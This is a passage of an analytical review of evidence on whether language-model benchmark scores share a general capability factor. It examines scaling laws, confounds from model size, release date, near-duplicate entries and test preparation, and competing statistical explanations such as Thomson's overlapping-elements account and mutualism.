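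Lewis offers some evidence for this, finding that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. METR's task set may have a similar problem, because it combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. The ECI and METR's time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but they may share the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

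But Lewis concedes that the steeper slopes prove little, because they would also appear if the newer benchmarks really did separate models more sharply and the equation had correctly allowed for this. Older benchmarks might have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the top. Either way, the objection doesn't change the ranking of models or the general rise in scores. It mainly affects claims about acceleration and forecasts that extend a straight line in ECI points far beyond today's models. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

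### From training compute to capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute increases, a pattern called a scaling law. This holds within a family of models, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta built using the same recipe. Families differ in how efficiently they use compute, so a law for one does not carry over to another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes a way to join the families using three equations.

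The first equation relates simple benchmarks to a few underlying capabilities:

B ≈ γ · S

B is a model's error on a simple benchmark, S is a short list of capability values for that model, and γ contains the benchmark's weights. The dot means multiplying each capability value by its weight and adding the results. Because B is observable, principal component analysis can supply both the weights and the capability values.

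The second equation relates capabilities to training compute, written F:

S ≈ θ log F + ν

Here θ and ν are constants for each model family that express how efficiently its training recipe turns compute into capability. Because the equation uses the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability.

The third equation predicts a more complex task:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + a

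E is the error on that task, and σ⁻¹ reverses the logistic curve so that a straight line can describe the relation. The weights β and the constant a are specific to the task. The method's central assumption is that family appears only in the second equation. Once we know a model's capabilities, who made it and how much compute went into it should not affect its predicted error. Within one family, substituting the second equation into the third gives an ordinary scaling law.

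Ruan and colleagues checked the first two equations on 77 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages, and less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. All the benchmarks contribute to the first component. The second mainly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

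Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. For any single family, this is weak evidence of a straight line, because most families contain only three to five sizes of model. For example, three models equally spaced on the logarithmic scale with capabilities of 0, 1 and 4 give an R² of 0.92, even though the second step is three times the first. The result is still convincing because the same pattern appears in many families, including some trained mostly on code and others on many languages.

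Their test of the third equation is most relevant to tasks that models still fail. They used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over several steps instead of answering one question. They precisely predicted GPT-4's performance on those tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 and those models' scores on simple benchmarks. They also used this method to predict several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models, with data only from models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

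This is evidence that performance on harder tasks follows from performance on easier ones, but it has two limits. First, the weaker models need to have had some success, because the weights β can't be estimated if all of them scored zero. Second, a capability that explains only a small part of the differences on ordinary benchmarks can be decisive for a particular kind of task. Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability drove the agent scores, so a prediction from the general component alone could have been wrong.

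Ho and colleagues found a similar relation for their capability score. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute in three Llama families of four models each. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units, or roughly 9 to 11 points on the published index. The increase varied a good deal between families, from 0.28 units for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2.

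Compute explains only part of the yearly progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that better training methods would have added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, more than half of the 0.55 units a year that the leading models gained. By that estimate, developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. The estimate is very uncertain, and the yearly saving could be anything from nothing to a factor of 50.

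General ability is much less closely tied to model size across families than within them. Ilić and Gignac compared the general factor with the number of parameters in 577 models and found a correlation of 0.54, so a linear relation with parameter count explains about 29% of the variance in general ability. The rank correlation is higher, at 0.62, because the relation is curved. General ability rises steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, then levels off and climbs slowly beyond 30 billion, as a logarithmic relation would. This result is compatible with the R² of 0.9 within families, because models from different makers also differ in their data and methods, and parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on.

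### Is the general factor only a measure of size?

If size raises every score, a factor analysis that leaves size out might produce a general factor that only reflects size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study is best understood as a proxy for scale. Psychologists do not face this problem, because people have no design parameter that strongly affects their scores on nearly every test.

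Kearns used 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average human rater. The tasks include spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between the parts was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. This figure is not comparable with the shares of total variance in other studies. The dominant factor was related to model size, with an R² of 0.47.

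Kearns then let the logarithm of parameter count influence the factors directly, and transformed the scores to follow a logistic curve starting at the level of random guessing. After these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that differences in model size had created the illusion of a general factor.

Another result in the thesis indicates that the split comes instead from the change in the shape of the curve, and that adding model size has almost no effect. When Kearns ran the analysis with the transformed scores but without model size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The transformation greatly magnifies small differences between scores close to the guessing rate, and many of those differences are due to luck. On a two-option test with 250 questions,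 models that only guess will typically score about three percentage points above or below 50%. Kearns's method also allows the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still lie behind all three, as in Burnell and colleagues' results.

The most direct way to test whether model size explains the correlations between benchmarks is to remove its effect from every score and see how much correlation remains. Kearns did this as a preliminary step. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variance the largest dimension captures, fell by only a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average correlation between cognitive tests in people.

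Size may still matter more than this suggests, because parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale. Two models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of text, and controlling for total training compute might reduce the correlations further. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns also did not remove near-copies from the sample, so it contains far fewer than 4,395 independent models.

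Kearns also tested how well the new method predicts scores. For each of the 19 parts, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted part to learn how they depend on those capabilities, and then predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single part, which tests working out when a person could have been somewhere. Predictions from parameter count alone had an error of 3.56, more than twice that of the principal components, which suggests that the components measure more than model size.

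So part of the general factor reflects scale, but a good deal of it does not. The factor would still be real even if scale explained all of it. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size is a cause of the general pattern, and this would support the claim that the factor rises as developers use more computing power.

### Gains beyond pretraining

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, the leading developers have relied increasingly on reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. These models write out long reasoning before they reply, which takes more inference compute, the computation used while answering.

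According to Ho and colleagues, every model that raised the highest capability score after October 2024 and before their data end in late 2025 was a reasoning model. A straight line fitted to earlier models would have slightly underestimated what followed. In their list, the reasoning model o1-mini, run at high effort, scores 2.16, higher than the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a much more expensive model that came out later and was OpenAI's attempt to advance mainly through pretraining.

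GPT-5 at high effort scores another 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, which is about a year of progress at the usual rate. Based on the average relation between compute and score in the Llama families, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to get the same gain with GPT-4.5's recipe. Estimates from the individual families range from 16 to more than 100 times. These estimates come from another company's much smaller models, so they show only roughly how much training compute can be replaced by better methods and more computation at answering time.

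A model's training compute has also become a less complete measure of what was used to make it. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), or on text that other models have written for the purpose. Ho and colleagues suspect that o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. If so, some of the compute behind o3's score went into training GPT-4.5. They left known distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason, but some probably remain because companies often don't reveal how they made a model.

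A model's capability score also depends on inference compute, so the same model can have several scores. The paper lists Claude Opus 4 with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 64,000. Their scores are almost equal, at 2.26 and 2.22, but part of the older Sonnet's score may be due to its higher limit. A scaling law for such models would need to account for pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation spent on other models and the effort allowed for each answer. Ruan and colleagues' second equation includes only one of these quantities.

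## How much of the correlation comes from the choice of models and tests

Every correlation reported so far comes from a particular set of models and tests, neither of which is a random sample. The tables of scores usually pool models from several years, and many include near-copies of the same model. Analysts mostly use tests on which current models differ, and developers train for these tests. All of this can make a general factor look stronger than it would in a different sample, and some of it can also make it look weaker.

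### Old and new models in one table

A model from 2019 will lose to a model from 2025 on almost any test, so tests will correlate highly across a set of models that includes both. *The Price of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper that builds a price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons as an example of an evaluation that covers a wide range of models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, which tests the understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily disagree with those on other tests.

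A standard formula from psychometrics shows how much the range matters. Suppose two tests correlate at r in a pooled sample, and we keep only a group of models with a narrower spread on the first test. If u is the new standard deviation on that test divided by the old one, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For r = 0.82 and half the spread (u = 0.5), this gives 0.41/√(0.328 + 0.168), or 0.58.

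The formula assumes that the relation is linear, that models scatter equally around the line along its whole length, and that we chose the group only by its scores on the first test. Benchmarks meet these conditions only roughly, because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. A group of recent models will also have a narrower spread on both tests. If the spread in the models' general level halves, rather than the spread on the first test, the correlation falls a little further, to 0.53.

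The correlations of 0.82 and 0.58 measure different things. Someone choosing between this year's models needs the 0.58. The 0.82 describes how scores have risen together over the years, which is weak evidence of a shared ability. Even if developers had improved mathematics and reading in two unrelated projects, both scores would have risen with time, so they would correlate strongly in a table that pools models from different years.

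### Removing the time trend

Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from this trend, using 39 major models released by seven organisations between February 2019 and December 2025. Eight of the 14 benchmarks have enough models in common to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations are positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with an average of 0.82. Most of the analysis uses a core set of five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs). Only 19 models have scores on all five, and the first component explains 90% of the variance among them.

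Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the differences from the line, which show whether a model is better or worse than expected for its release date. The trend accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other three benchmarks in between. All ten correlations among the differences were still positive. The table shows the first component's share of the variance in this and Krakauer's other main analyses.

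| Models included | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93% (22 models) | 90% (19 models) |
| All, time trend removed | 81% (22 models) | 77% (19 models) |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| After September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

Krakauer reports that removing the trend lowers the mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. However, the 0.82 appears to come from the table of eight benchmarks rather than the five tests behind the 0.71. If the first component explains 90% of the variance in five nearly equally weighted tests, their mean correlation should be about (5 × 0.90 − 1)/4, or 0.87. With the trend removed, the first component explains 77%, and the same calculation gives the reported 0.71. The drop on the five tests is therefore from about 0.87 to 0.71.

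A common time trend explains part of the factor's dominance, but not most of it. With the trend removed, the first component still explains 77% of the variance, down from 90%. If the five tests were unrelated, it would explain about 20% in a large sample. The trend accounts for around 60% of the variance between models on a typical benchmark, but models that score above the trend on one test usually do so on the others too.

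Adjusting for release date can remove too little of the correlation or too much. If progress was faster in some years than in others, a straight-line fit leaves part of the common trend in the data. Models released at the same time also differ in size, which tends to raise or lower all their scores together. But Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that later models have better data and training methods, so removing the effect of release date also removes real progress.

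### Did the factor weaken in 2024?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop from 92% to 77% in the five-benchmark column. Krakauer also reports a steeper drop on four benchmarks, from 92% to 64% after September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers first taking the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then beginning to specialise with reasoning models and tools such as code interpreters.

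The 64% is based on only four models and four benchmarks, so it is far too uncertain to support this. With four models, four columns of random numbers would on average give a first component that explains more than half the variance. Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor in this period. The evidence for one is also weaker than the published table suggests, because the table's second eigenvalue of 1.88 is too high. Four rescaled tests have a total variance of 4, and the first component explains 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second. The table's values for the two earlier periods are also larger than those in the paper's appendix, by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. Dividing 1.88 by the same factor gives 1.41.

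The drop from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, with seven models in each period and a clear first component in both. Krakauer argues that the time trend can't explain the drop, because models released within a few months of each other hardly differ in date. But the models in one period can still vary more in ability than those in the other. The first period lasts 13 months and includes both Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, which are 58 points apart on Krakauer's 100-point scale of general ability, while the second lasts only six months. On the four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73. We would expect that fall if the later models had about 55% of the earlier models' spread in general ability and the relationship between the tests stayed the same. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80%, and scores vary less as models approach a test's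 maximum score.

Krakauer's other evidence for a change is no stronger. When Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark analysis one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A statistical test places a break in early 2024 (p = 0.004), but each step includes all the models from the step before, so the results are not independent. Krakauer also concedes that the test cannot distinguish a trend from a change in structure.

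Krakauer puts the most emphasis on a rotation of the first component, whose weights on the five benchmarks turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample. The cosine between the old and new weights is still 0.99, where 1 means identical direction, so both sets would rank models almost identically. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the weights by 5.6 degrees, so the change depends largely on one model. Developers may well have begun to specialise in 2024, but these figures do not establish it.

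### Negative correlations that arithmetic produces

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and Krakauer sees this as evidence of trade-offs, such as knowledge against coding. But a mean close to this value is unavoidable. When K tests have equal weights, removing the first component means subtracting each model's average from each of its rescaled scores. Let e₁ to e_K be the results, v their average variance and c the average covariance between two of them. Then:

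e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K = 0 for every model

0 = variance of this sum = Kv + K(K − 1)c

c/v = −1/(K − 1)

If the variances are similar, c/v is the average correlation, which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's five weights are nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, so the observed −0.24 is almost exactly the value the arithmetic would give even if the remaining differences were pure noise.

The same problem affects Krakauer's check on whether the trade-offs are stable. In the four-benchmark data, four of the six pairs were negatively correlated both before and after the end of March 2024. With four tests, the expected average correlation is −0.33, so most pairs should be negatively correlated in any period.

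Individual pairs can still contain information. After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. Because the average is fixed, the other eight pairs must average about −0.44. Krakauer interprets the first pair as a reasoning group and the second as an execution group, but the first pair is also harder than the second. Models reach the ceiling of easier tests sooner, so the relationship between easy and hard scores is curved, and PCA can turn this curve into an extra dimension even if only one ability produces the scores.

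The data without the time trend are better evidence on trade-offs, because their correlations have no built-in negative average. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are the most negatively correlated pair after removing the first component, at −0.80, but they correlate at +0.47 in the data without the time trend. Models that are unusually good at school mathematics for their date also tend to be unusually good at graduate science. They may be relatively stronger at one, but being better at one doesn't seem to make them worse at the other.

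### Many copies of one model

Public leaderboards often contain many slightly retrained versions of the same model. Suppose a leaderboard listed each of the four models in the invented table 100 times. The correlation between mathematics and coding would still be 0.83, and the extra rows would add no new information. But a standard 95% confidence interval, which treats every row as independent, would narrow from between −0.65 and 1.00 to between 0.80 and 0.86.

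Copying some models more than others also changes the correlation. Hundreds of extra copies of models A and D would push it towards 1, because two points always lie on a straight line. Extra copies of B and C would push it towards 0, because those two have the same coding score. Because near-copies can bias the result in either direction, Ilić and Gignac removed them before their analysis.

Newer leaderboards have a related problem, because they list the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. Zhu analysed 96 such entries with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. Keeping one row per model left 89 rows but raised the main factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. Removing seven rows should not have such a large effect. The increase probably occurred because Zhu divided the common variance among three factors, even though every criterion Zhu used supported only one.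 Small changes in the data can then move variance from one factor to another.

### Tests on which current models differ

A benchmark is most useful when models get different scores on it, which favours tests of medium difficulty. Those tests also show models' general capability most clearly. Under the logistic equation used for the ECI, with a slope of 1, a model half a unit below a benchmark's difficulty should score 38%, and a model half a unit above it should score 62%. Models three and four units below the difficulty are also one unit apart, but they should score 5% and 2%. An error of a few points would hide that difference, so a test this hard for the models would correlate weakly with others even if it drew on exactly the same ability.

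Choosing tests of medium difficulty therefore raises the correlations, but this is partly justified because those tests measure better. The choice of subjects and formats is harder to justify. Factor analysis works best on a complete table, and unusual tests often have too few scores to include. Zhu left out APEX-Agents, a benchmark for AI agents, for this reason. MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark with images, went into a side analysis because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 entries to at most 66. The remaining correlations describe widely used tests, and rarely used tests might correlate less strongly.

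A small comparison in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) hints that the correlation depends on which tests are chosen. The paper ranks five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, by how well they play games through dialogue, and compares that ranking with four others using Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 0.60 for LMArena, where people vote for the better answer, 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 for BrowseComp, which tests web research.

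With only five models, these numbers are very weak evidence. Two random rankings would have a correlation of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. The paper calls its results descriptive. Much of the disagreement comes from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which is third in the games but 91st on LMArena. The other four rankings may also disagree with one another.

### Training for the test

Developers can prepare a model for a type of task without showing it the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured the effect on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). At the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then trained every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice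 questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and no significant difference remained between the older and newer models.

Two further experiments support the idea that practice explains the lead. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave this practice to only some of the older models, and those models gained a similar lead over the rest. The second changed the format of the questions. Newer models had no clear lead on HellaSwag or on ARC, a set of school science questions, when the software only checked which answer a model gave the highest probability. A large lead appeared once the researchers rewrote both tests to list the options in the question, as MMLU does, and the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when its options were no longer listed. Much of their advantage on MMLU was therefore skill at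 multiple-choice questions rather than wider knowledge.

Practising for tests can create a general factor. If newer models have practised for every popular test and older ones for none, the newer models will score higher on all of them, and the scores will correlate. Practice can also make compute seem to improve scores more than it does. When models were given equal practice, the gain since November 2023 in the best scores at a given level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Some of the yearly progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to better training methods may therefore come from better preparation for tests.

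But if developers prepare for different tests, practice lowers the correlations instead. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that this second effect was larger in their sample. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, then trained the models separately for each benchmark, using the same data for every model, and tested them again. The average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. For normally distributed scores, these averages correspond to Pearson correlations of roughly 0.73 and 0.93. After the training, the first component explained 86% of the variance. Unequal preparation had therefore hidden part of the common factor.

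The models in this study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so differences in size probably explain much of the remaining factor. Zhang and colleagues also used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and left out six with irregular results, such as benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve after training. Their results show what models could do after special training, and the scores of models used as released are less consistent.

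*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning. The method trains a model first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it when its answer matches the one it gives most often over many attempts. Before the method was applied, versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that developers had trained further for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the original. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished, but models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept their lead.

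Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. However, the practice they gave the original model was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have taught some of the same skills as the developers' training. Models did equally well on questions left out of the practice, which makes memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule out real improvement at this kind of mathematics.

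### Correlations among models of 2025 and 2026

Zhu's 96 entries come from the July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every model with the same software. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid or practical work, such as professional assignments and customer service. All pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component explains 79% of the variance.

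Even this sample mixes older and newer models, and release date accounts for about half of the variance in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, and the share is the same unstable statistic that jumped when Zhu removed near-copies. The range calculation gives a rough alternative estimate. If date explains half of the variance in general level and affects the tests only through that level, a correlation of 0.79 would fall to about 0.65 among models of the same date. The first component would still explain about 68% of the variance across 12 tests.

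*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares only two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, but they test very different skills. Their scores correlate at 0.72 across 34 frontier models released between June 2024 and March 2026. In a stricter set of 23 models, with one per release, the correlation is 0.65, with a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.84. Most of the scores were reported by the companies that made the models. This sample also covers a wide range, with coding scores from 17% to 81%.

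The range is much narrower among the best models. The top five in coding score within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, while their scores on GPQA Diamond differ by up to 9.1 points. The coding scores can hardly be used to predict which of the five is best at science. We would expect this even if both tests measured a single ability, because we can't infer much about a model's general level from a difference of about a point on SWE-bench Verified.

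## Whether one underlying ability causes the correlation

Benchmark scores correlate at roughly 0.65 even among models of the same date, but the correlation alone doesn't show what causes it. The general factor may only summarise the scores, as a consumer price index summarises prices without causing them to rise. Or it may represent a cause, such as an ability that a model uses in every task. The difference matters for step 4 of the argument, which holds that the tasks models still fail depend on the same factor. If the factor is an ability, improving it should help with tasks the model wasn't trained for. If it only summarises separate skills, a rise in the factor won't help with a task that needs some other skill.

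### Three explanations that fit equally well

Spearman thought g was a cause, a kind of "mental energy", and some later psychologists looked for it in the speed or efficiency of the brain. Krakauer suggests that the shared mechanism in language models could be the transformer, the network design behind almost all of them, or their common training in predicting text. But a feature shared by every model can't explain why some score higher than others. A better candidate would be how much general understanding of language a model has gained from training, since this would vary between models and affect every task.

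The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations don't require a single cause. Suppose that performance depends on a large pool of small, independent elements. For a language model, these might include knowing a chemical symbol, carrying a digit and working out whom "she" refers to. Each test draws on a random selection of elements, and the score is their sum. With 1,000 equally variable elements and tests that each use 730 of them, any two tests will share about 73% of 730, or 533. Each test then has a variance of 730 units and the two have a covariance of 533, so they correlate at 533/730, or 0.73. In general, if each test uses a share p of N elements:

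r = p²N / pN = p

This equals the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found among 591 models, but the example contains no general ability at all.

Thomson's elements also reproduce the finer pattern that Spearman took as evidence for g. If two tests use different shares of the pool, p₁ and p₂, their correlation is √p₁ × √p₂. Because this is a product of one number per test, a factor analysis would find a single factor, with a loading of √p for each test. A model's score on that factor is the total of all its elements. By this account, Spearman's figures for the schoolboys would mean that classics used 98% of the elements and music 49%. David Bartholomew and colleagues revived Thomson's account in 2009.

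Benchmarks probably share many elements, because nearly all require a model to read a question, follow instructions and write an answer. However, elements that every current model has mastered, such as basic grammar, can't produce a correlation. A 73% overlap among the skills on which models still differ is a much stronger assumption.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words. In a simple version with two abilities, each has its own potential, a₁ or a₂, and gains m units for every unit of the other:

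x₁ = a₁ + m·x₂

x₂ = a₂ + m·x₁

If the two potentials are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.43, the correlation is again 0.73. In a language model, the abilities would have to help each other during training. For example, learning to program might make it easier to learn to follow written instructions, and vice versa. We can't tell from the scores of finished models whether this happened.

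Krakauer treats stable trade-offs between benchmarks as a sign that the factor is causal and not just statistical, and finds mixed evidence. With the first component removed, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the period to March 2024 and 0.13 in the following six months, while the correlations between some other pairs barely changed. These values are very uncertain because each period includes so few models. Even perfectly stable groups of benchmarks would not show that the factor is causal, because they would also occur under Thomson's account whenever some tests share more elements than others.

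### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for language models' scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve only this ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do many things.

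The history of AI includes examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict barely sorted text from the web and outperformed programs designed for single language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether the correlation came from one underlying ability or from differences in developers' resources. Suppose a developer's total effort adds the same amount to all of a model's scores, and its priorities add a separate random amount to each. If the variance from total effort is 2.7 times the variance from priorities, any two benchmarks correlate at 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. The general factor then measures how much developers invested. Controlling for release date would not remove this effect, because companies that release models in the same month can have very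 different budgets.

Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. They should if one underlying ability causes the correlation, but not if the correlation comes from developers working on many separate abilities, since no developer would have worked on this one. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects a selection effect, in which benchmarks attract more attention if the top models do badly on them.

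Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if any good training improved everything. Burnham considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than a small second component in the scores, on which Claude models stand out. But he adds that developers might buy such data even if the skills it teaches transfer well to other tasks.

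A more direct test is to train a model in one domain and measure how its performance changes in the others. The explanations predict different results, although only the separate investment explanation rules out any transfer.

| Explanation | What the general factor measures | Effect of mathematics training on coding |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | The level of that ability | Coding improves if the training raises the general ability and not just skill at mathematics |
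| Overlapping elements | The total of all elements | Coding improves as far as it uses the elements that the training strengthened |
| Mutual strengthening | Growth that abilities have passed on to one another | Coding improves as it develops further |
| Separate investment | The developer's total effort | None |

### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac also ask whether the factor measures intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier defined artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete a *novel* standardised task. A model that has learned from vast numbers of similar questions may be showing expertise rather than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac therefore use the neutral term "artificial general ability".

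Ilić and Gignac discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two Jeopardy! champions. Detterman argued that Watson's designers had built it for that quiz show, and that experts should write a new battery of intelligence tests for computers. At the first level of the challenge, the designers could supply data and algorithms after seeing the tests. At the second, the computer could use only what it already had, and Detterman would count only success at this level as true intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think language models may have partly met the second condition, since developers know they should not train on benchmark questions. They also point out that models often generalise poorly and make errors that most people would easily avoid.

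Ilić and Gignac's data can't show whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. The human ability closest to intelligence in this sense is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They found no separate factor for it, but two of their three tests of it were mathematical, and they concede that none was a good measure. Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement, but their paper leaves the matter open. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that at least part of the factor reflects achievement, because giving the models equal practice removed most of the newer models' lead at a given level of compute.

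Achievement can still be general, because a pupil who works hard in every subject will get good marks in all of them, and so will a model whose developer pays for training in every subject. The model's performance in a subject outside its training depends on how well what it learned transfers.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores and found that, for most of them, the gains had not carried over to other domains. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and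 received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the better of their two imitation-trained versions.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
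| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Training by imitation nearly doubled the mathematics average but lowered scores on six of the eight other tests. This would not happen if a single ability determined every score, because raising one score would then raise the others. Reinforcement learning produced a similar gain in mathematics and raised every other score, which would not happen if each score depended on an entirely separate ability.

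Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index is 80% on the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine). Without the planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose to six times its starting value, the index falls to about 15%. The average gain on the remaining three tests is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 26 in mathematics. The paper reports an average score of 60.0 on the four tests after reinforcement learning, but the individual scores average 51.0.

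Scores on ACPBench jumped by about the same amount after both kinds of training, which suggests that the base model's low score had some cause other than an inability to plan. The model may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form. The same problem could explain some of the losses after imitation. HaluEval requires yes-or-no judgements, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% probably means that the model rarely gave a usable answer. Some of the apparent transfer, whether good or bad, is therefore a change in how models answer.

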